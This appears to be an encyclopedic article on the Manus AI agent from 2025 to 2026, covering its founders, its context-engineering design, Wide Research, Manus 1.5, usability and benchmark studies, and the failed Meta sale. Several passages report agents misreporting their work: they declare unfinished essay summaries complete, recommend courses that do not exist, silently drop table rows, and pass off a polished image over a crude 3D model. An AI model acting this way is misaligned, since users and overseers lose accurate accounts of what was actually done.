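# Manus after its launch: Wide Research, Manus 1.5, Browser Operator and integrations

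## Manus, Xiao Hong and the product plan of June 2025

Manus is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as browsing, writing files and running code, rather than only answering questions. Butterfly Effect, a start-up whose chief executive is the Chinese entrepreneur Xiao Hong (also called Red Xiao), launched it on 6 March 2025. The company presented it as the world's first general agent, meaning one that should be able to do any task a person can do on a computer. Three main releases followed that year. Wide Research, released in July, ran many agents on one task. Manus 1.5, released in October, was faster and built complete web applications. Between September and December, the company added connectors and a browser extension, Browser Operator, which let Manus act in the user's own accounts.

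### The founders and the launch

Xiao began building tools for the messaging app WeChat as a student in Wuhan, with classmates who, he admits, had more technical skill. According to ChinaTalk's *Manus*, a profile from shortly after the launch, he sold one of his WeChat products to the Chinese firm Minglue Technology, left Minglue in 2022 and made Monica, a browser extension that started as a kind of "ChatGPT for Google". Yichao "Peak" Ji, who had dropped out of high school at 17 to write a web browser, joined him in late 2022 and is now chief scientist. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered $30 million for the company in early 2024, but Xiao turned it down.

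Manus launched with a polished English-language video and early access for YouTubers. Everyone else needed an invitation code, and some codes sold second-hand for more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), according to TechNode's *Manus AI reports $90 million annualized revenue* (2025). RAISE Summit's *Manus AI Founder, Tao Zhang* puts the waiting list at 3.5 million people before the company opened access in May. The company claimed a better score than OpenAI's Deep Research on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. But it released no detailed technical paper, and no code or model weights (Fortune, 2025), so outsiders had little evidence to judge the product by except the demonstrations and the company's own claims.

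In his many interviews, Xiao showed more interest in products than in artificial general intelligence. In a January 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, he ruled out building large models unless he had a big enough business. Investors looked down on "shells", applications built on somebody else's model, but he told them that "if you can perfect the shell, that's still a big deal".

Around the launch, Xiao gave the journalist Zhang Xiaojun a much longer interview, which a blogger, 立委 (2025), summarised in *Xiao Hong (Red)*. In this account, Xiao proposed a "new Andy-Bill law", after Andy Grove of Intel and Bill Gates of Microsoft. Intel kept making faster chips, and Microsoft kept using up the speed in software that people wanted. He expected application companies to do the same with stronger models. He advised founders to guess what models would be able to do next, build the product for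 it, and wait. The blogger openly admires Xiao and would invest in him "without hesitation", so the phrasing may owe as much to the blogger as to Xiao.

Manus' *The First Annual Letter*, from March 2026, opens with the shortest version of Xiao's idea, in a line attributed to him: "AI shouldn't just think, it should also do." The rest of the letter also uses "I", but its closing lines explain that "I" means everyone on the team, so its stories and promises belong to the company. The product's name reflects the same idea, since Manus says it comes from the Latin motto *Mens et Manus*, mind and hand. Xiao has also kept using the label "general agent", most recently in a September 2026 post that Bianews reported in *Manus创始人肖弘：Manus早于Codex和Claude cowork出现* (2026).

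His hopes for it are less usual in the industry. He told one interviewer that white-collar work "may be a detour for mankind", a century of sitting still that has brought diabetes and high blood pressure. If AI took over desk work, he said, people could go back to moving about and looking after their minds and bodies.

### How a task runs

Manus uses a language model from another company. ChinaTalk suspected it was Anthropic's Claude, and a Manus co-founder confirmed it. According to Amazon's *Manus Selects AWS to Power General Purpose AI Agent Serving Millions Globally* (2025), by December 2025 Manus was also using Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers.

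Ji explained the reasons for this in an essay of 18 July 2025, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*. At his previous start-up he had trained models from scratch, and the arrival of GPT-3 made them irrelevant overnight. At Manus, the team used other companies' models and worked on the text given to them. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Context engineering means deciding what an agent keeps in that window, what it stores elsewhere and how it retrieves what it has stored. The team can ship such changes in hours, whereas retraining a model takes weeks. The product also improves when a supplier releases a better model, in line with Xiao's Andy-Bill law.

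Every task gets its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in the cloud. The machine has a network connection, a command line, a file system and a browser, according to Manus' *Introducing My Computer*. Suppose a user asks for a table of hotel prices. The model reads the request and picks one action from a list of tools, such as opening a travel site. The virtual machine carries out the action and returns the result, in this case the text of the page. The program adds the action and the result to the end of the context, and the model reads the whole context again before picking the next action. This repeats until the table is done. An average task takes about 50 such tool calls.

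Tizkova wrote *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers* for E2B, which supplies the cloud machines. She describes a planner agent that splits the request into subtasks and executor agents that carry them out. Ji's loop presumably runs inside each executor.

All this rereading costs money because providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. Manus reads about 100 tokens for every one it writes, because the model reads a long record to write a short command. Caching makes this affordable. As a model reads, it computes intermediate values for every token. A provider that stores these values, in a KV-cache, can skip that work when the next request begins with exactly the same text. Ji writes that Claude Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of fresh input at the time and $0.30 per million tokens of cached input.

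An invented example shows how much hangs on this. Let a task begin with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and let each step add 1,000. By the fiftieth step the context holds 54,000 tokens, but over the whole task the model has read

$$\sum_{i=1}^{50}\bigl(5{,}000 + 1{,}000\,(i-1)\bigr) = 1{,}475{,}000$$

tokens. At the full price that reading costs $4.43. With perfect caching the model pays the full price only once for each of the 54,000 tokens, and the total falls to about $0.59.

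However, the cache is usable only up to the first difference. A timestamp at the top of the instructions, precise to the second, would make the cache useless for everything after it. Manus therefore adds new material to the end of its context and avoids changing what is already there. The list of tools also stays the same because it is near the beginning. When a tool would be inappropriate, the program keeps its description but prevents the model from choosing it. Related tools share a name prefix (`browser_`, `shell_`), so the program can easily block or require a whole group.

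Caching makes a long context cheaper but doesn't shorten it. A few web pages or PDFs can overflow the window, and Ji has found that models do worse on very long inputs even when the inputs fit. Summarising or deleting old material is risky because nobody can tell which detail will matter ten steps later. Ji therefore uses the virtual machine's file system as outside memory. The model writes what it finds to files and opens them again when it needs them, and the program removes from the context only what it can restore. It can drop the text of a web page if it keeps the address, or the contents of a document if it keeps the file's location.

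One of these files is a checklist named `todo.md`, which Manus keeps rewriting during long tasks. Each rewrite puts the plan back at the end of the context, where the model is less likely to overlook it. Manus also keeps error messages in the context so that the model does not repeat failed steps. Repetitive tasks are a harder problem. When Manus reviews 20 résumés in a row, the model tends to copy its own earlier steps and sometimes makes things up. Ji's remedy in July was to slightly vary the wording and layout of the record in the context. Two weeks later, Wide Research instead gave the items to separate agents.

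Ji acknowledges that the team arrived at this design by trial and error, rebuilding its framework four times. He gives no measurements apart from the prices and averages, so his essay is good evidence of how Manus worked in mid-2025 but weaker evidence that these methods beat the alternatives. In December, a follow-up with the same title, *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Schmid, 2025), drew on a webinar with Ji and reported that the design had changed, notably in how several agents work together.

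### The plan of June 2025

On 26 June 2025, three weeks before Ji's essay, Manus acknowledged two problems in a post titled *What we saw in the past three months*, signed by the "Manus Team" rather than Xiao. Many users did not know what to ask of a tool that was supposed to do anything. Tasks also took longer and cost more than people expected, which discouraged them from experimenting. The second problem follows directly from the design, since a task of fifty rounds is bound to be slower and more expensive than a single answer from a chatbot.

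The company responded in three ways. It offered Chat Mode for small questions and for working out what a larger task should be. It added Playbooks, which gave newcomers templates and examples for common jobs. It also claimed that in three months Manus had become twice as fast and costs had fallen to a fifth. It attributed this to changes in architecture and infrastructure, but didn't say which tasks it had measured or whether the costs were its own or its users'. The size of the cost cut is believable, since caching alone saves more than that in the example above, but no outsider could check it or the new speed figures that came with Manus 1.5 in October.

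For the months ahead the post laid out three lines of work, each starting from something the company had seen users do:

- **Gathering information.** Research had become one of the strongest uses. The company planned tasks that repeat on a schedule, better search, access to specialised data, and a feature it was already calling Wide Research.
- **Producing files.** Slides, images, video, audio and reports were to get better. Users were also building websites, and Manus 1.5 carried this line from documents to working software.
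- **Working across apps.** People move between email, calendars, shared drives and task lists all day, and the company wanted Manus inside those programs. Connectors and Browser Operator came out of this.

This plan is modest for a general agent. Almost everything on the list is office work, which the company chose by looking at demand, much as Xiao's interviews would suggest. The end of the post is more ambitious. The team hoped that Manus would become the default starting point for any question, help to write most working documents, and eventually serve as a "third hand" that anticipates what its user needs.

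### Thirty-one beginners

A Carnegie Mellon University study also found the first of the two problems in the June post, that people did not know what to ask for. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, the conference version of a 2025 paper, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) reviewed 102 products marketed as AI agents. They found three kinds of promise: to operate other software, to create things such as slides, and to research and advise. They then turned each promise into a task and watched 31 people attempt it with Manus or Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent.

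The tasks asked participants to plan a three-day holiday with flights and lodging, make slides for a ten-minute talk, and decide how best to spend $2,000 on their own development. Each participant did two of them in an hour-long video call, thinking aloud. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. They filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

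| Task | Operator, mean score | Manus, mean score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 | 0.043 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 | 0.184 |
| Slide making | 69.8 | 90.6 | 0.012 |

Manus clearly outperformed Operator on slides, where Operator kept getting stuck at the login pages and bot checks of online slide editors. The other two differences are less certain. Each score comes from 9 to 13 people, seven participants did the same task with both agents, and Shome and colleagues did not correct for making three comparisons. With the usual correction, only the slides result would remain significant.

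Participants liked both agents and mostly finished their tasks, which the researchers had chosen for being easy, but the study still identified five barriers. The first, which is close to the company's own diagnosis, was that participants could not tell what the agent could do or how much they had to spell out. Some treated the opening prompt as a bet they had to get right, which the researchers call "prompt gambling". Others typed only the first step of their task, and the agent treated that step as the whole task.

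The remaining barriers appear after the task has started. The agents acted as though users already trusted them, asking for passwords or planning a trip without first asking whether the traveller wanted one bed or two. They also offered few ways for users to work with them. One participant wanted a pause button, and another found that removing a block of text from a slide seemed to take longer than making the other seven slides. Their progress reports buried the important moments in detail, a complaint directed more at Manus. The agents were also bad at evaluating their own work, and Manus recommended courses to one participant that did not exist. Of the 31 participants, 14 ran into at least one operational error, and when Operator froze, some did not realise that anything had gone wrong.

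Playbooks and Chat Mode can help a user decide what to ask, but they do much less to help someone stop a running task, correct a detail or check whether the courses are real. The study had no comparison group using a chatbot or doing the tasks by hand, so it is hard to say how far the barriers are specific to agents. Its participants were also beginners using the products of 2025, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT.

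### Sale, reversal and a new start

The business still grew quickly. Ji announced revenue at a yearly rate of $90 million in August 2025, and on 17 December Manus reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription income projected over a year. Twelve days later the company announced that it was joining Meta, which paid more than $2 billion according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Although Butterfly Effect had moved its head office from China to Singapore in July 2025, an office of China's planning agency prohibited the purchase on 27 April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports both this order and a temporary ban on Xiao and Ji leaving China. An unnamed source close to the deal told the newspaper that Tencent, HongShan and other earlier investors raised money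 to buy the shares back from Meta. The company announced its return to independence in August, as TechNode's *Manus Says It Will Resume Operating as an Independent Company* (2026) reported, and completed it on 1 September. On 8 October it announced a funding round of more than $500 million, led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, at a valuation that Lianhe Zaobao put at $4 billion. On 30 November Xiao registered another company in Beijing, called 蝴蝶新生, roughly "Butterfly New Life". He owns all of it, its capital is 1,000 yuan and its stated business includes AI software, according to 东方财富网's *Manus创始人在北京成立蝴蝶新生科技公司* (2026).

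## Wide Research: many agents working on one task

Manus released Wide Research on 31 July 2025, five weeks after naming it in the June plan. When a request covers many similar items, such as a comparison of a hundred products, the feature assigns each item to a separate agent. The company promoted it as its biggest update since March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Manus Unveils AI Research Features to Take on OpenAI Service* (2025).

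Ji presented Wide Research in a video that VentureBeat described. He asked Manus to compare 100 sneakers, and it started 100 subagents, each of which looked up one shoe's design, price and availability. Within minutes he had a sortable table, as a spreadsheet and as a web page. In another demonstration, the agents designed posters in 50 visual styles and returned them in a ZIP file. At first, only subscribers to the Pro plan, which cost $199 a month and came with 19,900 credits, could use the feature. By 29 October, Manus had opened it to all subscribers, including those on the $19 and $39 plans.

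Manus' unsigned launch post, *Introducing Wide Research*, described Manus as "a one-of-a-kind personal cloud computing platform". Each session had a virtual machine behind it, so a user who could start a hundred sessions with one request would control a small computing cluster by chatting. The company wanted to give each user 100 times the computing power, a figure that describes the hardware working on a request and does not measure how good the answer is. The post also called the release a milestone in exploring "the scaling laws of AI agents". A scaling law is normally a measured curve, for instance of how a model's errors fall as its developers train it with more computing power, and Manus published no such curve.

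The launch post tied Wide Research to the idea of a general agent, since every subagent was a complete Manus that could take on any task. Other multi-agent systems gave each agent a fixed role, such as manager, coder or designer. Without fixed roles, the company did not have to decide in advance what kinds of work the system would handle.

### From one request to a hundred agents

The launch post left out how the parts fit together. The company explained that three months later in Manus' *Wide Research*, its post of 29 October, which sets out five steps:

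1. The main controller reads the request, works out which parts depend on each other, and writes a separate assignment for each item.
2. It starts a subagent for each assignment. Each has its own virtual machine, internet connection and full set of tools, and an empty context window.
3. The subagents all work at the same time, each on its own item.
4. They report to the controller as they finish, and have no contact with each other.
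5. The controller merges the reports into one table or document.

The fourth step is hard to reconcile with the launch post, which called Wide Research "a protocol for agent-to-agent collaboration" and described collaboration as its key. By October the company was presenting the lack of contact between subagents as a strength because, it said, one subagent's mistake cannot mislead the others. The two descriptions are compatible only if "collaboration" means communication between the controller and its subagents.

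Isolation also prevents subagents from noticing when their results are inconsistent. If one records a shoe's list price and another records a resale price, the controller has to catch the mismatch at the end. *AgentFugue* (2026), a study of how agents working on the same task should communicate, uses this design of planning, searching in parallel and merging as a baseline called "Naive-Multi-Agent".

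Manus' documentation page, *What is Wide Research?*, reports tests with up to 250 items. A shorter help page with the same title gives limits of 20 simultaneous subtasks and 50 credits per subtask. Ji's video showed 100 subagents running together, so the company may have added the limit of 20 later.

The cap matters for quality because Manus promises in its October post that each subagent will research its item as deeply as Manus would if that item were the whole task. An example data analysis in Manus' *What are credits?* took 15 minutes and used 200 credits. At that rate, 50 credits last less than four minutes.

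### The claimed threshold at nine items

Manus justified the design by claiming, in the October post, that an agent working through a list alone researches the first five items properly, becomes vaguer over the next three, and makes up plausible entries from about the ninth. The company calls this the "fabrication threshold".

It gave no data for the number and didn't list tasks, models or error counts. The documentation attributes a threshold of 8 to 10 items to unnamed research, but the same page describes entries getting shorter at items 10 to 20 and errors increasing only after item 30. A threshold that varies this much is unlikely to be a fixed property of language models. It presumably depends on the model, how much text each item adds, and what the agent does with that text. Ji's use of files as outside memory should by itself let a single agent get further down a list.

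The evidence for a general decline is better. *How to Stop AI from Slacking Off*, a developer's blog post, describes an attempt to summarise 53 student essays scattered across different websites. General agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 got through just over 10, and specialised products such as Deep Research managed nearly 20. Manus covered all 53 with Wide Research but fell short without it. Most of the agents that failed stopped early and declared the job finished, although an earlier attempt with DeepSeek had produced mostly invented summaries. Single agents did therefore fail on long lists in late 2025, but on this task they failed after the ninth item, usually by leaving work undone.

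The October post also argues that a bigger context window would not help. It says that models recall the middle of a long text less reliably than its beginning and end, and that they tend to rush to a summary once an answer gets long because they are trained largely on short chatbot exchanges. Both points are plausible, and the second fits the essays that the agents skipped. But the post is wrong that the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the context. In standard attention, a language model relates tokens by comparing each one with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the length. Going from 200,000 to 400,000 tokens roughly quadruples it. Exponential growth would be much faster, because every further 200,000 tokens would multiply the work by the same factor.

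Quadratic growth is enough for the company's argument anyway. If ten subagents with 40,000 tokens each replace one agent with 400,000, the total attention work falls to a tenth:

$$10 \times 40{,}000^2 = \tfrac{1}{10} \times 400{,}000^2$$

### A hundred items, worked through

Suppose a user wants 100 items researched and each takes 5 minutes. One agent needs 500 minutes, more than eight hours. With 100 subagents running at once, the research takes about 5 minutes, plus the time to merge the results. With the limit of 20, it takes five rounds, or 25 minutes. Dividing the task shortens the wait, but the agents do 500 minutes of work in all three cases.

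These times assume that every item takes equally long. *EffGen* (2026), which describes its own system for running agents, points out that when agents run in parallel, the slowest subtask determines the total time. If one shoe took 20 minutes to research, the whole table would take at least that long.

At the cap of 50 credits each, the 100 subtasks could use 5,000 credits. That is about $50 at the Pro plan's rate and more than the standard monthly allowance on either cheaper plan at launch (1,900 and 3,900 credits). The help page still says that Wide Research uses fewer credits than doing the same task without it. This is plausible because a single agent would have to reread a much longer context at each step. In the earlier example, an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 per step. If each item needs ten steps, a single agent that kept everything in its context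 would read 504.5 million tokens over the 1,000 steps, while a hundred subagents would read 9.5 million in total. The real gap is smaller, since the single agent would have to discard old material long before its context reached a million tokens, but dividing the work would still use fewer tokens.

Merging brings back part of the original problem. If 100 subagents each return a 2,000-token report, the controller has to read 200,000 tokens, a length at which models overlook things by the company's own reasoning. Table rows of 100 tokens each would total only 10,000, so the risk is greater for long written reports than for tables like the one in Ji's demonstration. The October post says only that the controller can devote its full context to merging.

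Errors add up as well. If each item is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

On average two entries are wrong, and the user does not know which ones. The errors won't be fully independent, because the subagents may share a model and consult the same misleading websites. This makes a flawless table somewhat more likely, but tables that do have errors will have more of them. Even if the fiftieth item gets the same care as the first, as the company promises, someone still has to check the table.

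### What the benchmarks found

When Wide Research launched, VentureBeat objected that Manus had published no benchmarks, comparisons or technical explanation. There was no evidence that dozens of subagents did better than one capable agent working through the list. The October post gave a technical explanation but still no measurements.

ByteDance researchers soon published a test for this kind of work. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 questions based on real user queries, half in English and half in Chinese. Each asks for a complete table, such as one listing every concert Taylor Swift gave on tour between January 2010 and May 2025, with date, name, country, city and venue. That table has 533 rows. Human annotators took an average of 2.3 hours and consulted an average of 44 web pages per question. The introduction names Manus as an example of an advanced agent,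 but the researchers did not test it.

They did test a similar design. Seven models tried the questions alone and then in a simple multi-agent system, in which a main agent divided the question, subagents searched in parallel and the main agent combined their answers. The strictest measure is the share of tables with no error at all. A gentler one, item F1, gives credit for individual cells and penalises both wrong cells and missing ones. Four of the seven models scored as follows, averaged over four attempts:

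| Model | Item F1, one agent | Item F1, several agents | Perfect tables, one agent | Perfect tables, several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9 | 62.2 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 52.6 | 57.3 | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.0 | 57.4 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 1.1% | 3.0% |

All seven models scored 3 to 7 points higher on item F1 with several agents than with one. But the multi-agent systems made at least twice as many searches and page visits, and more than three times as many with Claude, so some of the gain may come from doing more work. The best system got only 5.1% of tables completely right (7% in the later conference version of *WideSearch*), compared with 20% for people working alone.

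The agents missed correct entries more often than they added wrong ones. Wong and colleagues attribute this partly to the main agent, which often failed to break a question into a complete set of searches. Wide Research has the same weakness whenever the user does not supply the list of items, because no subagent will look for an item the controller leaves out.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WIDESEEK-R1*, came closer to providing the missing scaling curve. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to act as both the lead agent and the subagents, rewarding it for correct final tables. The lead agent could only hand out subtasks, up to ten at a time, and wait for the answers. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same data to work alone. On WideSearch, the team of agents scored 40.0% in item F1, compared with 28.1% for the single agent. DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly 170 times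 larger, scored 41.3% working alone.

They then varied the number of subagents. The trained model kept improving up to ten, the highest number tested. The untrained model improved at first but got worse at ten, which they think was probably because conflicting answers overwhelmed the lead agent. Letting the untrained model work alone for more steps also soon stopped helping, which suggests that the benefit of dividing the work is more than extra effort. Manus relies on models from other companies, so in this respect its controller is more like the untrained model, though its models are far more capable than one with 4 billion parameters. The experiment can't settle whether quality holds up at 250 subagents.

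A later system, *WebSwarm* (2026), scored 9.8 points higher in item F1 on the English questions than a single agent using the same model. The evidence therefore favours several agents for research that splits into separate items.

Stronger models have made a bigger difference than dividing the work. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a WideSearch score of 65.7, and by June 2026 the highest score listed in LLM Stats' *WideSearch* was 80.8, for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.6 Sol leads the runs published in OpenRouter's *WideSearch* as of August 2026, with an item F1 of 84.0 at $0.83 and 2.3 minutes per question. It used a single search loop of up to 25 turns and read only excerpts of search results. OpenRouter used half of the questions for this run and warns that models may have memorised some public answers, so the comparison with 2025 is rough, but the rise of about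 26 points over that year's best single agent is far larger than the 3 to 7 points that dividing the work added then. This undercuts the October post's claim that the problem was architecture, not model capability, and is what Xiao's Andy-Bill law would predict.

Agents still rarely produce complete tables. GPT-5.6 Sol does so 21% of the time, about as often as people working alone. *Ko-WideSearch*, a Korean test of twenty web agents, shows the same gap between cells and rows. In one case, the item F1 was 92.8, but the score fell to 53.7 when a whole row had to be right. Searching more or spending more did not close the gap.

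Dividing the work helps less when the parts have to fit together. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared one agent with several on building whole programs, using GPT-5.6 Sol. At equal cost, the team did not outperform the single agent on either of two benchmarks. With equally strong subagents, it did better only after spending about four times what the single agent spent on average. Manus advises against using Wide Research when each step depends on the last, or for fewer than ten items. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that the time saved depended on how well the main agent organised the work, not on how many subagents ran at once.

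### Hands-on tests

The 53 student essays are the closest thing to an independent accuracy test of Wide Research. *How to Stop AI from Slacking Off* describes the summaries as complete and accurate, but gives no error count or credit usage. It also reports rebuilding the method in a day with OpenAI's Codex, using a separate Codex process for each essay, with equally satisfying results. This suggests that the improvement came from dividing the task rather than from anything specific to Manus. The post also says, without evidence, that Manus' subagents are calls to a lightweight model, which contradicts the company's description of them as full Manus instances.

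The Rio Times' *Manus A.I. Review* describes a less successful test, based on two weeks of work on two live websites in March 2026. The reviewer asked Manus to fix 43 articles and return a table to verify the work. Manus returned 37 rows with no warning about the other six articles, which the reviewer found missing by counting the rows. Giving each article its own agent should prevent such omissions, but the reviewer does not say whether Wide Research was running. Manus decides when to use the feature, and users cannot switch it on. The Rio Times also cites users who reported spending 900 credits or more on one moderately complex task.

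## Manus 1.5: faster tasks and complete web applications

Wide Research sped up only jobs that could be split into many similar items. The company released Manus 1.5 on 16 October 2025 to speed up all other tasks too. In *Introducing Manus 1.5*, Manus reported that it had rebuilt the agent's engine and that the average task now took just under 4 minutes, down from 15 in April. The new engine could use extra reasoning time and computing power on harder tasks.

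The release came in two versions, Manus-1.5 for subscribers and the cheaper Manus-1.5-Lite for everyone. Both are versions of the agent, though some press reports called them AI models. The company also added Collaboration, which lets several people work with Manus in one session, and Library, which keeps all the files Manus has made for a user in one place.

### From a request to a running application

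The largest addition was full-stack web applications, meaning web programs with a server, a database and user accounts as well as visible pages. Suppose the owner of a pottery studio asks for a site where customers can book classes. A static page can show the timetable but can't remember who has booked. The company listed the parts that Manus 1.5 can build without giving their order, but the job would probably go something like this:

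1. Manus researches and writes the descriptions of the classes and generates pictures, using the same tools as for any other task.
2. It writes the pages that customers see and the server program that receives their bookings, and installs whatever software packages it needs.
3. It sets up a database of classes, customers and bookings, so that a booking made today is still there tomorrow.
4. It adds registration and logins, so that customers can see their own bookings.
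5. It starts the application, opens it in its own browser and behaves like a customer. If a booking fails to appear, it looks for the fault, changes the code and tries again.
6. The owner looks at a live preview, points to any part of it and describes a change in words. If the change makes things worse, the owner can return to an earlier version.
7. Manus publishes the site, at the owner's own web address if there is one, for everyone or only for chosen users.

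Afterwards the owner can see visitor numbers and get an email when someone books. The application can also include AI features, such as a chatbot that answers questions about the classes. The features listed at launch did not include card payments.

The fifth step most needs outside checking. Clicking through a site will reveal a dead button, but it is much less likely to reveal that two customers can take the last place at the same moment, or that one customer can read another's bookings by changing a number in the web address. An agent that overlooked such a case while writing the code may well overlook it again while testing. According to the Center for AI Safety's 2026 report on newer agents, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and results improved when a separate critic agent inspected it and sent it back for revision.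 Manus did not say whether 1.5 separates the builder from the tester.

Many products already built websites from a description, but the company argued that a general agent has an advantage over them. Dedicated builders only make the site, while Manus could also research the subject, write the content, study the visitor data and turn the findings into slides, all within one task. The pottery studio's owner would not have to copy text and figures between programs, and Manus would still have the original research when it interpreted the visitor data.

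That is a good argument about convenience, but it isn't evidence that the resulting application is better, and Manus published no comparison with a website builder. A single long task also has a drawback, which Ji had described in July. Models do worse as their context fills up, and by the time Manus analyses the visitors, its context would contain the research, the code and every round of testing.

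In *I Built a Working App in 4 Minutes, Thanks to Manus 1.5*, Dogra (2025) asked Manus-1.5-Lite for a travel planner for India, the same request Dogra had recently given Google's AI Studio. The user would enter a place, the number of tourists and the dates, and the application would use Google's Gemini model to produce a plan and show it as a timetable. Lite built the application in about four minutes, and it worked in Dogra's testing. A second request changed its colours to orange and grey. Dogra called it one of the best attempts so far at building an app without code, but did not compare it with the Google version point by point.

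This was an easy request because it needed a form and a call to a model, but no accounts or stored data. It therefore didn't test the logins or the database. Dogra mentions no failures and gives no credit count. At the rate in the company's data-analysis example, four minutes would use about 53 credits, within the 300 a day that Dogra says free users received for Lite. Larger jobs could still go badly after the 1.5 release, as The Rio Times' reviewer found in March 2026.

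### Fifteen minutes to four

*Manus 1.5 AI lands to let you create full-stack web apps* (Chien, 2025) gives the exact averages as 15 minutes 36 seconds in April and 3 minutes 43 seconds in October, so the average task became 4.2 times faster. The company did not say which or how many tasks it timed, or whether it used the same ones in both months. If it averaged whatever tasks users requested, the average would also fall when they requested smaller ones.

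There is a specific reason to suspect this. After April, Manus had introduced Chat Mode for small questions, and the company has not said whether those count as tasks. Suppose that by October half of all requests were questions that took half a minute. If $T$ is the average time in minutes for the other half, then

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times T = 3.72$$

and $T$ is about 6.9 minutes. The longer tasks would have become 2.2 times faster, which is still a large gain but only about half the advertised one. If four in five requests were short questions, the average would have dropped this far without any improvement in the longer tasks.

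Measuring from April also makes the new engine's improvement look larger. In June the company had already claimed that speed had doubled over the previous three months, so some of the gain since April probably came before 1.5.

Manus also reported a 15% improvement in task quality on its internal benchmarks and a 6% increase in user satisfaction, but these figures are harder to interpret. It did not publish the benchmarks or explain how it scored them, so 15% could mean that more tasks succeeded or that the average score rose. The satisfaction increase is small. On a five-point scale, it would raise an average of 4.0 to 4.24. The company did not separate the effect of its engine from that of better models, although Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the month before.

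Manus's quality figure also depends on who graded the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for freelance work and tuned it to match human verdicts on older agents. It passed 17.9% of the projects by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. If Manus used a model to grade its benchmarks, its quality figure could be too high for the same reason.

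Manus promised "Unlimited context" in its announcement on X, which TestingCatalog reproduces. On its own site, it described only "an expanded context window for single tasks", which is still limited, and gave neither the old size nor the new one. The most charitable reading of "unlimited" is that a task can continue indefinitely because the agent uses files as external memory. But the agent then has to know what to fetch, and neither a larger window nor external memory guarantees the company's further claim that "no important detail is lost".

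### 240 freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, provided outside evidence on how well Manus did paid work. It collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers on the platform Upwork had already completed. The projects included 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio editing, data analysis and web games. Each came with the brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished version. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some had taken over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

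The agents received the brief and the files and were told not to ask questions. Three trained evaluators then compared each result with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good as the human's by this standard. Individual evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, and the researchers rechecked every project that an agent had passed.

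Manus came first with an automation rate of 2.5%, succeeding on six of the 240 projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed with 2.1%, or five projects each, then GPT-5 with 1.7%, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent with 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.8%. The six projects Manus succeeded on were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were mainly the cheaper ones.

A lead of one project could easily be luck. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the agents' work in pairs, which gives credit for coming closer even when both agents fail. They converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and set the human professionals' score at 1,000. Manus again came first, with 509 to Grok 4's 468. That gap means Manus would win about 56 of every 100 comparisons with Grok 4, counting ties as half. This supports the ranking, but all the agents scored far below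 the professionals.

The agents often failed in basic ways. Evaluators found 45.6% of their deliverables to be of poor quality, 35.7% incomplete and 17.6% corrupted or in unusable formats. Some videos ran for eight seconds instead of the eight minutes requested, and a house could look different from one view to the next. Many agents failed because they couldn't check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development. The successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and interactive charts.

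None of this tested Manus 1.5, although the index appeared in the month that version was released. Mazeika and colleagues write in their appendix that they generated the vast majority of the Manus work in June 2025 and the rest in September. Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists the tested version as Manus 1.0 and has a separate entry for Manus 1.5 with the same score. The table combines the leaderboard as of July 2026 with three scores from November, which Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, takes from Anthropic's comparison at the launch of Fable 5.2. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

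| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Manus 1.5 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.9% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The rebuilt engine did not raise the number of projects that clients would accept. This doesn't refute the company's 15% figure, since work can improve and still fall short of a professional's. The index is also a poor test of the main new feature in 1.5, because it excludes back-end development, the server side of a web application, which the researchers considered too hard to judge on their evaluation platform. It also leaves out much ordinary writing, because AI could already do it. Manus should therefore succeed far more than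 2.5% of the time on reports and slides.

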